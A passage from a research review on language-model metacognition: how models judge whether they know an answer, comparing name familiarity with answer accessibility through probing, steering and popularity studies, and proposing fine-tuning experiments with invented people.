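| Consistency of the wrong answers | Questions | Average J |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 840 | 0.413 |
| 20–40% | 178 | 0.486 |
| 40–60% | 71 | 0.571 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.591 |
| 80–100% | 31 | 0.808 |

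J rose at every step although the model never gave a correct answer. If J measured access to the correct answer, it should have stayed low. Sixteen misses don't prove that the model could never produce the right answer, since an answer with a 10% chance would be missed in all 16 samples about 19% of the time. But when one wrong answer takes up nearly all the samples, it leaves less room for the right one, so hidden access of this kind would tend to lower J rather than raise it.

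The accessibility account predicts this pattern, because wrong answers also count. The result fits the account's claim about intensity better than its claim about amount, since questions that drew many different answers had the lowest J. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's experiments, by contrast, people gave higher judgments when a question had more possible answers. The two findings may not conflict, since 16 different answers in 16 samples could each be a weak guess, but they show that "more content" can mean different things.

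As with Koriat's misleading questions, the data are evidence against a monitor that detects only the correct answer, but not against one that detects any stored answer, correct or not.

Other explanations are harder to rule out because the highest group has so few questions. If the official answers to a few of them were incomplete or mistaken, the model's confidence might have been justified. Training the model to judge its own knowledge could also have taught it to rely on consistency, because consistent answers are more often correct.

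### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They gave each model additional weights and a probe that produced a confidence score before the model answered. They defined accuracy, the training target, as the probability the model gave to the correct option.

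Yax and colleagues compared the resulting confidence with accuracy and with consistency, which they defined as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when a single option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if it is not. Questions on which a model is reliably wrong therefore separate the two measures.

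Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. For medicine, those topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

On the held-out medical and scientific topics, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For one Qwen model tested on medicine, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was highly confident on many questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option, although its training had penalized this kind of error. Across models, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency.

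In arithmetic the order reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency. For the same Qwen model, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across models, the correlation with accuracy was higher by an average of 0.27. Yax and colleagues think this happened because the arithmetic test was much closer to its training set. They had held out multiplication by a single digit but trained the models on harder multiplication and on easy addition and subtraction.

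Two further results support this explanation. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine and science, their confidence went back to tracking consistency, and models trained on medicine or science showed the same pattern even in arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency relative to accuracy.

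The order of learning also fits. On science and medicine, confidence first began to track consistency on both training and held-out questions. Later it tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out ones. Models seem to learn first that a clear preference for one option means the answer is probably right, which is a general rule, and then how they perform on particular questions.

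Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to the knowledge of an outside observer, who can learn from examples which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Judgments that track accuracy in arithmetic are therefore not evidence for direct access, because a model that has learned it is poor at multiplication is judging from the type of question, much as the predictor based on other models' failures does. The additional weights may also have learned to do the sums. A judge that can work out the correct option and tell which option the original model prefers could predict the model's errors without monitoring any memory.

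The link with consistency is also hard to interpret. The probe sat at the end of the network, so it may have been simply reading off the answer probabilities that the network was about to produce. When Yax and colleagues moved it to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, while the advantage for accuracy in arithmetic almost disappeared. But the options were in the prompt when the model made its judgment, so it did not have to recall an answer. Consistency here measures how strongly a model prefers one visible option, which is only part of what Koriat meant by accessibility.

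Fu and Yax compared questions that already differed in how accessible a wrong answer was to the model, rather than changing that accessibility themselves. The questions may also have differed in how familiar their subjects were.

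## How much do models judge from the names and wording of a question?

When a model can readily produce an answer to a question, the question's subject is often familiar too. To study the effect of familiarity, researchers compare names that appear often in a model's training texts with names that appear rarely or never.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish language models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models were asked about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names in each domain. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented names were in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Each prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was or what the place was.

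Brzezinka recorded the models' activations at the last token of the prompt, before they began to answer. One measure was how concentrated the activity was within a layer, which is one stage of the model's processing. If unit i has activation aᵢ, its share of the layer's activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and the concentration is the sum of the squared shares, Σᵢ pᵢ². Four equally active units each have a share of 0.25, which gives a concentration of 0.25. If their activations are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first unit's share is 0.75 and the concentration rises to 0.58. A second measure used the entropy of the shares. Brzezinka also trained a probe on the activations.

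The table gives the range of AUROCs for athletes across the four models, using the better of the two concentration measures. The last row includes only comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group.

| Athletes compared | Concentration | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
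| Famous only, right and wrong answers | 0.68–0.78 | 0.58–0.93 |

Chance scores here are above 0.5 because Brzezinka reported whichever layer worked best and counted a separation in either direction. With randomly shuffled labels, the best layer scored above about 0.70 to 0.74 in 5% of runs. Those runs compared 84 names. The last row has only 42, so its chance scores could be even higher.

All the athletes in the second row are real, so the signal does not depend on the odd spelling of invented names. In the third row, the models distinguished much less clearly between obscure athletes and invented ones. The signal therefore mainly reflects how well known a name is.

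A familiar name did not guarantee a correct answer. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes from each of four models and had another language model grade them. From smallest to largest, the models got all five answers right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. More lenient grading, which allowed for answers cut off by the length limit, raised these numbers to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smallest model's activations separated famous names from obscure ones almost perfectly, but the model often credited famous athletes with achievements they never had.

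Among the famous athletes, no measure reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. The probe scored 0.93 for the largest model, but that model gave wrong answers for only nine athletes. The probe scored 0.58 for the smallest model, which had the most even split of right and wrong answers. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate relation between the measures and correctness.

Variation among the five sampled answers appeared to predict correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But this test included the obscure and invented athletes, for whom correct answers were rare or impossible, so a measure that only separated famous names from the rest would also have scored well.

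The Bielik models almost never acted on the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it did not prevent them. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 7 of the famous athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones.

### What a contrast with invented names leaves open

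Gemma's refusals to answer questions about invented names are consistent with every account of knowledge judgments, because such a name is unfamiliar and has no stored answer. Obscure real names control better for spelling, but the model usually lacks the answers to questions about them too.

To separate the accounts, an experiment needs familiar names with unknown details, like Booth and his shoe size, and obscure names with known details. Brzezinka's comparison among famous athletes comes closest to the first combination, because every name is familiar and only the correctness of the answers varies. However, the models were asked to say who each athlete was, so they could choose which details to give. Their errors were often unnecessary additions, such as an invented championship, rather than failed attempts to answer a specific question. Brzezinka also did not ask the models whether they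 could answer.

The second combination is harder to find among real names. An experimenter would need rarely mentioned people or works about which a model reliably gets at least one fact right. The usual way of choosing names can exclude these cases, as it did in the best-known study of how models recognize names.

### Changing the familiarity signal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of a model's activations that respond to known or unknown names. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest, including any obscure name for which the model got just one fact right.

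They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and the model's activations contain more or less of it at each token. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For example, a feature that responds to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones has a separation of 0.85. To find a feature that worked for all kinds of names, they calculated each feature's separation for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one whose lowest separation was highest. They repeated this with the signs reversed to find a feature for unknown names. The best features were in the middle layers.

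The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features responded even in sentences that ask for no fact, such as "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men". This suggests that they reflect recognition of the name rather than access to a particular answer. But the known and unknown labels came from the model's answers, so the features could also reflect the model having some facts available.

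To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations while the model was processing a question:

new activations = old activations + α × feature direction

where α sets the strength of the change. This technique is called steering. It leaves the question and the model's weights unchanged, so it can alter the familiarity signal without teaching the model anything.

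Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals overall. In one example, it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, after the model had refused to answer without steering. Editing the weights to stop the model from producing the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

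These results are hard to explain if refusals depend only on whether the answer is stored, because steering does not change what is stored. They are weaker evidence for choosing between cue familiarity and accessibility, because steering changed the familiarity signal and probably also what the model could retrieve. Some attention heads, which are components that copy information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. The unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was known, and the known-name feature increased it. A model might therefore refuse because the name seems unfamiliar or because it cannot retrieve the answer.

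Ferrando and colleagues also asked the models directly about names, with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Adding the unknown-name feature weakened the preference for "yes" over "no" for known names. Adding the known-name feature slightly strengthened the existing preference for "yes" for unknown names. Answering such a question is closer to a knowledge judgment than refusing is, but knowing a player differs from being able to answer a given question about that player.

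The researchers also looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The best feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. A model may thus have a signal of uncertainty separate from name recognition. But the analysis did not control for how familiar the names were, so familiarity may explain some of the feature's success.

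In a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka found larger effects from steering in both directions. The steering direction was the average activation for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Without steering, Gemma-4-12B refused to answer for 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. Steering toward familiarity eliminated refusals in all three groups, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. Steering the other way made it refuse for every famous athlete.

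Steering by the same amount in random directions produced garbled text instead of refusals, so the refusals were not just a result of disturbing the model. But directions other than familiarity might also cause refusals. Brzezinka also applied the steering throughout the reply, so it may have changed how the model wrote the answer as well as any judgment it made beforehand.

Refusals also depend on when a model has learned to be cautious. In a larger set of names, Gemma refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies. A refusal rate can therefore change even if the model's estimate of its knowledge stays the same.

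Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traces how features influence one another while the model produces a reply. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that the model declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this default. Features that respond to known names can inhibit it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model often invents facts when these features inhibit the default by mistake.

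This mechanism could explain why a model tries to answer a question about a familiar person's shoe size. Recognizing the name would remove the default refusal before the model had established that it knew the shoe size. As in Reder's account of people, familiarity would influence early on whether the model attempts an answer. But a model usually knows many facts about people whose names are familiar, so a feature that responds to those names could partly reflect the availability of those facts.

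### Popular names and popular answers

Comparing famous names with invented ones cannot show degrees of familiarity, so for the second study Brzezinka chose 1,200 real names ranging evenly from the least to the most viewed on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented ones. A probe learned to distinguish popular names from invented ones in each of 12 models. Its scores also rose with page views in the models with extensive Polish training, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, but the correlations were at most 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models.

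Two of the Polish models are general models that were trained further on Polish text. After that training, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. We would expect this increase if the signal reflects how often a model has encountered a name.

In this sample, familiarity also predicted whether answers were right. The largest Bielik model was right 6% of the time about the tenth of names with the fewest page views and 68% of the time about the tenth with the most. Even after Brzezinka controlled for page views and domain, the familiarity score improved predictions of errors for both this model and the largest Qwen3 model.

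The earlier study found no reliable relation among famous athletes. The two results are compatible because familiarity and available answers rise together across the full range from obscure to famous. Controlling for page views removes only part of this overlap, since page views are an imperfect measure of how often a name appeared in training.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate three kinds of exposure that usually go together: the popularity of a question's subject, the popularity of the model's answer, and how often the two occur together. They asked up to six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the subject or answer, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both.

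Ni and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability that the model gave to each token of its answer:

c = (1/T) Σₜ P(token t | question and earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. They then calculated partial rank correlations. To find the separate contribution of the subject's popularity, for example, they ranked all the values, removed the parts of popularity and confidence that the other two measures could predict, and correlated what remained.

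Wrong answers are the most informative because a model's confidence in them cannot come from having produced the correct answer. The table shows the partial correlations for wrong answers, averaged across models.

| Questions | Subject's popularity | Answer's popularity | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | .05 | .19 | .26 |
| Song performers | .04 | .11 | .33 |
| Players' birthplaces | .16 | −.01 | −.03 |

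For films and songs, the popularity of the film or song had the weakest relation with confidence in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Models were more confident in a wrong director or performer when that person often appeared alongside the film or song. This fits the accessibility account, because a wrong answer that is strongly linked to the question should be easy for the model to retrieve.

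For basketball players, the order reversed in all three models tested. A player and a city rarely appear in the same article, so co-occurrence varied little. The models also repeatedly gave the same well-known cities, and only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct. The subject's popularity may have mattered more here because the other two measures varied less. With right and wrong answers taken together, the subject's popularity had the weakest relation in 7 of the 15 combinations overall.

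These correlations understate what familiarity might do to a knowledge judgment, because Ni and colleagues measured the probability of an answer the model had already chosen, which is close to a measure of accessibility itself. A familiar film title could make a model more likely to say it knows the director without making any one director's name more probable. To test this, researchers would have to collect J for the same questions before the model answers and compare it with the same three measures.

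The data may also contain obscure names whose details the models know. Ni and colleagues divided the co-occurrence of the subject and the correct answer by the subject's popularity. This ratio is high for a little-known film if most texts about it name the director. Among questions with similar co-occurrence, models were more accurate when the ratio was higher. But partial correlations that held co-occurrence constant generally showed the opposite, with models more accurate about more popular subjects. An experimenter should therefore choose these questions by testing what each model can answer, not from popularity figures alone.

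*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) varied the popularity of the wrong answers while keeping the question and the correct answer the same. The study gave 22 open models four-option multiple-choice questions. The models were right 45% of the time when they chose an unpopular option and 3% of the time when they chose a popular one, but their average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in both cases.

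Much of this difference in accuracy comes from the design. Most correct answers were unpopular, and in some conditions every wrong option was more popular than the correct one, so a popular choice was very likely to be wrong. Replacing randomly chosen wrong options with the most popular ones hardly changed accuracy in some models. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of questions went from 44.9% to 45.5%. The confidence figures are evidence that models did not discount popular answers enough, not that popularity raised their confidence.

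### Predicting errors from the question alone

The familiarity signal depends more on the name in a question than on the surrounding words. In Brzezinka's second study, probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC when "Who is" replaced its Polish equivalent before the same names. For names the probes had not seen in training, this still held in the Bielik models, but the probes in Gemma-4 kept only 74% to 93%.

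The rest of the question matters more for predicting whether an answer will be right. A model may be better at science than history, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Flaws in the answer key can also make the result predictable. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error, though he worked in both. A probe can learn that models often fail questions about people's fields without detecting anything about what a particular model knows.

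Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimated how much of a probe's success such clues could explain. They had Llama-3-8B answer a set of questions, recorded which answers were right, and trained a probe to predict those results from Llama's activations. They then trained the same kind of predictor on the output of Sentence-BERT, a model with only 22.7 million weights that converts a sentence into a list of numbers. This second predictor had no access to Llama's activations, so it had to rely on the question.

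Seo and colleagues call its score the approximate question-side effect, or AQE. They estimate the contribution of information about the model itself as

model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE

The table shows the results for several question sets. "New topics" means that the predictors were tested on topics left out of their training.

| Question set | Probe | AQE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
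| ParaRel, same topics | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, without yes/no or numerical questions | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.116 |
| The same Mintaka questions, new topics | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, without comparison questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |

On familiar ParaRel topics, the question alone predicted Llama's errors almost as well as Llama's own activations did. Both predictors did much worse on new topics, but the AQE fell further, so the high original score depended heavily on information about which topics Llama handles well. Like Xia's predictor, which is based on other models' failures, the question-only predictor could predict many of Llama's errors without examining Llama itself.

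Seo and colleagues tested a simpler predictor, the probabilities of Llama's most likely first tokens when it was told to answer in one word. These probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69 on the original ParaRel topics and 0.73 on new ones. They reflect how accessible an answer is to the model, and the result suggests that they generalize to new topics better than a probe trained on the old ones.

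The formula for the model-side contribution assumes that the two kinds of information add up:

A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model)

where A is the AUROC. This cannot be literally true, because a useless predictor has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. If the question contains no useful information and the model's state gives an AUROC of 0.7, the sum is 1.2, which is impossible. The difference is easier to interpret as the improvement that the activations provide over the question alone.

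Even this improvement can be misleading when the two kinds of information overlap. Suppose the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, the model's state alone also gives 0.80, and both identify the same errors. Using them together still gives 0.80, so the estimated contribution of the model's state is zero even though the state is informative. If the two kinds of information are more useful in combination, the improvement can instead overstate what the model's state would provide alone.

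The estimate also depends on how much Sentence-BERT can extract from a question. Seo and colleagues chose a small model because it stores few facts, but it may also fail to recognize many names that are familiar to Llama. A probe on Llama's activations could use that familiarity to predict errors, and the formula would count the benefit as model-side information. The difference can therefore include cue familiarity as well as access to the answer. Giving the question-only predictor each name's page views would remove some of this familiarity from the estimate, but not all of it, because page views only partly reflect what a model saw in training.

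## How can fine-tuning set familiarity and knowledge separately?

*LMEnt* (2025) reviews other measures of exposure, such as counts of the documents in which two terms occur together, but like page views, these are only estimates. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) says that tracing real facts through a model's training data is often intractable. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing facts. If a person exists only in texts that an experimenter wrote, the experimenter controls exactly how often that person appears in the model's training, and the model can't have learned anything about the person elsewhere. The experimenter can then fine-tune the model on many texts that mention the person's name and few or none that state a particular fact about them.

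This control covers the whole name but not its parts. An invented name like "Thomas Bright" still consists of two ordinary English words, and a model's training data may mention real people with that name.

### FictionalQA

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write documents about invented events. GPT-4o first wrote 100 short event summaries. Each prompt gave it a year and a few random words for inspiration, and told it to avoid science-fiction topics such as time travel. GPT-4o then expanded each summary into a fact sheet of people, places, dates and causes, and turned each fact sheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.

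Finally, it wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in total. One question is which entrepreneur is responsible for the AI-driven ice cream carts (Lila Sorvino). To filter out questions that could be answered by guessing or general knowledge, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each one with and without the document. They kept the questions it failed without the document and removed exact duplicates, which left 3,036.

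They then trained Llama and Gemma models on the documents, mixed with ordinary web text so that about 5% of the samples were fictional. The training did not include the questions. In one experiment, they left a third of the events out of the training and tested the model on four-option questions about all the events. The results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Events | Correct before training | Correct after training |
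|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points for events in the training texts and by 12.9 points for events the model had never read about. Training on web text alone produced no such rise, so the model learned something from the fictional documents, but apparently little about the specific events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned general patterns in the texts.

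Implausible wrong options may have helped the model answer correctly. One question about an event left out of training asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. The options are "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles", and only one of these is a person. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the model often preferred it before training. Learning to reject it does not explain the whole effect. Excluding questions where the model had initially preferred that option, it learned to answer 21% of the questions it had first got wrong about included events and 19% of those about omitted events.

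An experiment on knowledge judgments that counted the full 13.4 points as new knowledge would therefore be badly mistaken. It would also be unable to separate familiarity from knowledge, because the documents that make an event's names familiar also teach the facts about it. Included events have familiar names and available answers, while omitted events have neither. As it stands, FictionalQA therefore supplies only questions for which the cue-familiarity and answer-accessibility accounts predict the same judgments.

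Another version of the training set comes closer to separating familiarity from knowledge. It includes every event but leaves out one document in each of the five styles. A question based on an omitted document concerns people and places that appear in ten other training documents. But all the documents about an event come from the same fact sheet, so the answer may appear in those ten as well. For example, two questions from different documents about one event both have the answer "Lake Ypsilon". An experimenter would have to search the training documents for each answer and delete the sentences that reveal it.

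### Invented people

Sets of invented people make it easier to add or remove one fact at a time, because each person has the same list of attributes. *TOFU* (2024), a dataset for testing whether models can forget, covers 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author from preset attributes such as birthplace and gender.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated 100,000 fictional people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random and inserted them into sentence templates. The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city where the person worked. Because the first five attributes are random, a model can't infer one from another, as it might guess a real person's native language from their birthplace. Experimenters can also calculate how well a model would do if it knew only how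 common each value is across the population. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, use this as a baseline. A model that predicts a person's attributes better than the baseline must have learned something about that person.

Template sentences are less natural than FictionalQA's documents, but an experimenter can control them completely. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* uses a compromise. Its 2,048 facts are about invented entities, such as Cultramive, a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Varied natural documents paraphrase each fact, and the researchers set the number of exposures in each language.

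### Crossing name exposure with fact exposure

The following proposed experiment uses 240 invented people and asks the same question about each, such as "In which city does Marta Velding live?" The people fall into six groups of 40.

| Texts with the name | Texts that also give the city | Filler texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 500 | 10 | 490 |
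| 500 | 40 | 460 |

The filler texts mention the person but not the city. They keep the total number of name exposures equal within the first three rows and within the last three. Without them, a person whose city appears in 40 texts would also have a more familiar name than one whose city never appears. The full set contains 66,000 short texts, which the experimenter should shuffle so that no group comes last in training.

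Most filler should give almost no information about the person, as in "The office forwarded a letter to Marta Velding." If it says that she is a dentist who keeps bees, the 500-text groups will have both more familiar names and more facts the model can retrieve, so the accessibility account would also predict higher judgments. Some filler should pair her name with the question's other words ("Marta Velding rarely leaves the city where she lives"), since texts that give the city also make this combination familiar. In a variant, the experimenter could replace half of the uninformative filler with texts about jobs and hobbies, which would add related content without changing the name count or access to the city.

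The answers need balancing too. If each group uses the same 40 real cities once, no group has more familiar answers than another. In the groups where the model never learns a city, the experimenter still assigns one for scoring, and random guessing among the 40 will be right 2.5% of the time.

Equal exposure to a fact does not guarantee equal knowledge of it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models learned new facts about real entities more readily when those entities had appeared often in the models' original training data. Ten statements of a person's city could therefore teach a model that fact better when the person has 500 mentions than when they have 50. The experimenter should measure how often the model produces the right city and, for the main comparison, choose groups with equal rates.

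A pilot run could find suitable numbers, or an algorithm could adjust them during training. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), an algorithm repeatedly tested a model on four fictional texts during training and changed how often the model saw them based on the results. The model acquired the knowledge, though the test scores were noisy. In the crossed design, filler could offset any differences in name exposure caused by these adjustments.

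### A second answer for the same name

Fine-tuning can separate two effects that the word-pair experiments mixed, where repeating a cue made it more familiar but also gave it a competing answer. Suppose the question is where Marta Velding lives now, and training has two stages.

| Condition | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Competing answer | 20 texts say she lives in Lisbon | 20 texts say she now lives in Oslo |
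| Familiar name only | 20 filler texts mention her | 20 texts say she now lives in Oslo |
| Less familiar name | No text mentions her | 20 texts say she now lives in Oslo |

The first two conditions differ only in the competing answer, and the last two differ in how familiar the name is. Each condition would use different people. The Lisbon texts may make it harder for the model to learn the right answer, Oslo, so a change in its judgment could reflect weaker access to that answer as well as the presence of a wrong one. For this reason, the model should also answer each question many times.

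### Facts described as unknown

In another condition, the fine-tuning texts would state that nobody knows where a person lives. People take longer to say "don't know" when they have been told that a fact is unknown than when they have been told nothing about it. To make the same comparison with a model, one group of names would appear in these texts, and another would appear equally often in texts that refer to the person's city without naming it. For both groups, the correct judgment is that the model can't name the city.

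These texts should not mention any candidate answer. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false makes models believe the claim. A sentence such as "It is not true that Marta Velding lives in Oslo" could therefore teach the model that she lives there. The judgment prompt also has to ask whether the model can name the city, because a model that remembers the texts could reasonably treat "nobody knows" as an answer.

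### Questions asked in the opposite direction

A model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to produce it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*." They randomly assigned name-description pairs to groups. In one group the name always came first, and in another the description did. Each group had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings.

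When the largest GPT-3 model was given a description and asked for the name, it was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had learned with the description first, but 0.0% of the time for facts it had learned with the name first. For those facts, it didn't even give the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training set. Adding more wordings or using other model sizes did not help.

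This contrast is useful for studying knowledge judgments because the order of the fact changes access to the answer almost completely but should hardly change a judgment based on familiarity, since Hawthorne and *Abyssal Melodies* appear equally often in either order. The contrast is cleanest if one copy of a model learns the fact with the name first, another copy learns it with the description first, and both then judge whether they can say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

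Whether the first copy "knows" the answer depends on the test. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six models on the same kind of data and asked them for names in both open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. They scored each open answer by how many of the correct answer's words it contained.

| Order in the training texts | Open question | Four options |
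|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

Models fine-tuned on text with the name first could usually pick out an answer that they almost never produced. Models fine-tuned with the description first produced the answer easily but chose it from a list at about chance. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start recall from the names in a prompt, which doesn't help a model choose among names if it learned the facts only from description to name. When they asked one model to write down the relevant fact before choosing, it credited *Abyssal Melodies* to one of the wrong names on the list.

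The judgment prompt should therefore specify whether the model must produce the answer or choose it. The contrast also reveals less about direct access, because it's unclear whether a fact learned in one direction is in storage for a question in the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in the forward direction leaves the weights needed for the reverse direction at zero. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) present evidence suggesting that even models that have learned to answer in both directions store the two directions as separate entries. On that view, a memory monitor that reports no answer to a reversed question would be working correctly.

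*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders largely removes the reversal failure. As a check, an experimenter can train a third copy of the model on the fact in both orders. If that copy still can't answer, something other than direction is making the question hard.

### The same question for several copies of a model

In all these comparisons between people or facts, the wording of the question may affect the results. One name may sound more famous than another, and some cities may be easier to guess. The best protection is to train several copies of the same model and randomly choose which facts each copy learns.

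With eight copies, for example, four could learn where Marta Velding lives while the other four receive filler about her instead. A fresh random draw would decide which four copies learn each of the other facts. Each question would then be answerable for half the copies and unanswerable for the rest, with the same wording and the same number of name exposures. The effect of knowledge on the judgment for one question is

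D = average J in the copies that learned the fact − average J in the copies that did not

Suppose the averages are 0.75 and 0.65 for Marta Velding, and 0.45 and 0.35 for a man with a less plausible name. Velding's name makes the model more confident, but D is 0.10 for both people.

This design also prevents a predictor from detecting errors from the question alone. A predictor that uses only the question gives the same score to all eight model copies. Since half the copies learned the fact and half did not, its AUROC for distinguishing the two groups on each question is exactly 0.5. Any higher AUROC must come from something that differs between the copies.

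The main analysis should compare copies by which facts they were assigned rather than by which questions they answered correctly. Some facts are easier to learn than others, and every copy taught those facts may answer more of them correctly. If cases are sorted by correctness, the wording of a question again helps predict the result. Sorting by assignment avoids this. Facts that the training failed to teach will make D smaller but will not create an effect where none exists.

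*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models' descriptions of their own behavior. Different models agree with test items at strongly correlated rates, so a model could describe itself fairly well by describing a typical model. Only behavior that differs from other models' can test its self-knowledge. Researchers can create such differences with randomized copies.

Running eight copies is practical with small models. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,320 separate training runs for each setup, one for each text. Even three copies would improve the FictionalQA experiment. If each copy's training data left out a different third of the events, every event would be new to one copy and familiar to the other two. But the names would still be more familiar to the two copies that learned the facts, unless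 the third copy were trained on filler text about the same people.

### Checking what the training changed

Before collecting judgments, an experimenter has to confirm that training changed familiarity and knowledge as planned.

| Check | Method | Result if training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Name recognition | Probability of the surname after the first name | Higher with 500 mentions than with 50, and equal among groups with the same number |
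| Sampled production | 20 answers to each question | Mostly right for facts in the texts, near chance for the rest |
| Multiple choice | Four cities, all taught equally often | About 25% right for facts not in the texts |
| New phrasings | Wordings absent from that person's texts | About as accurate as familiar wordings |
| General knowledge | Questions about real people and places | Little change from before training |

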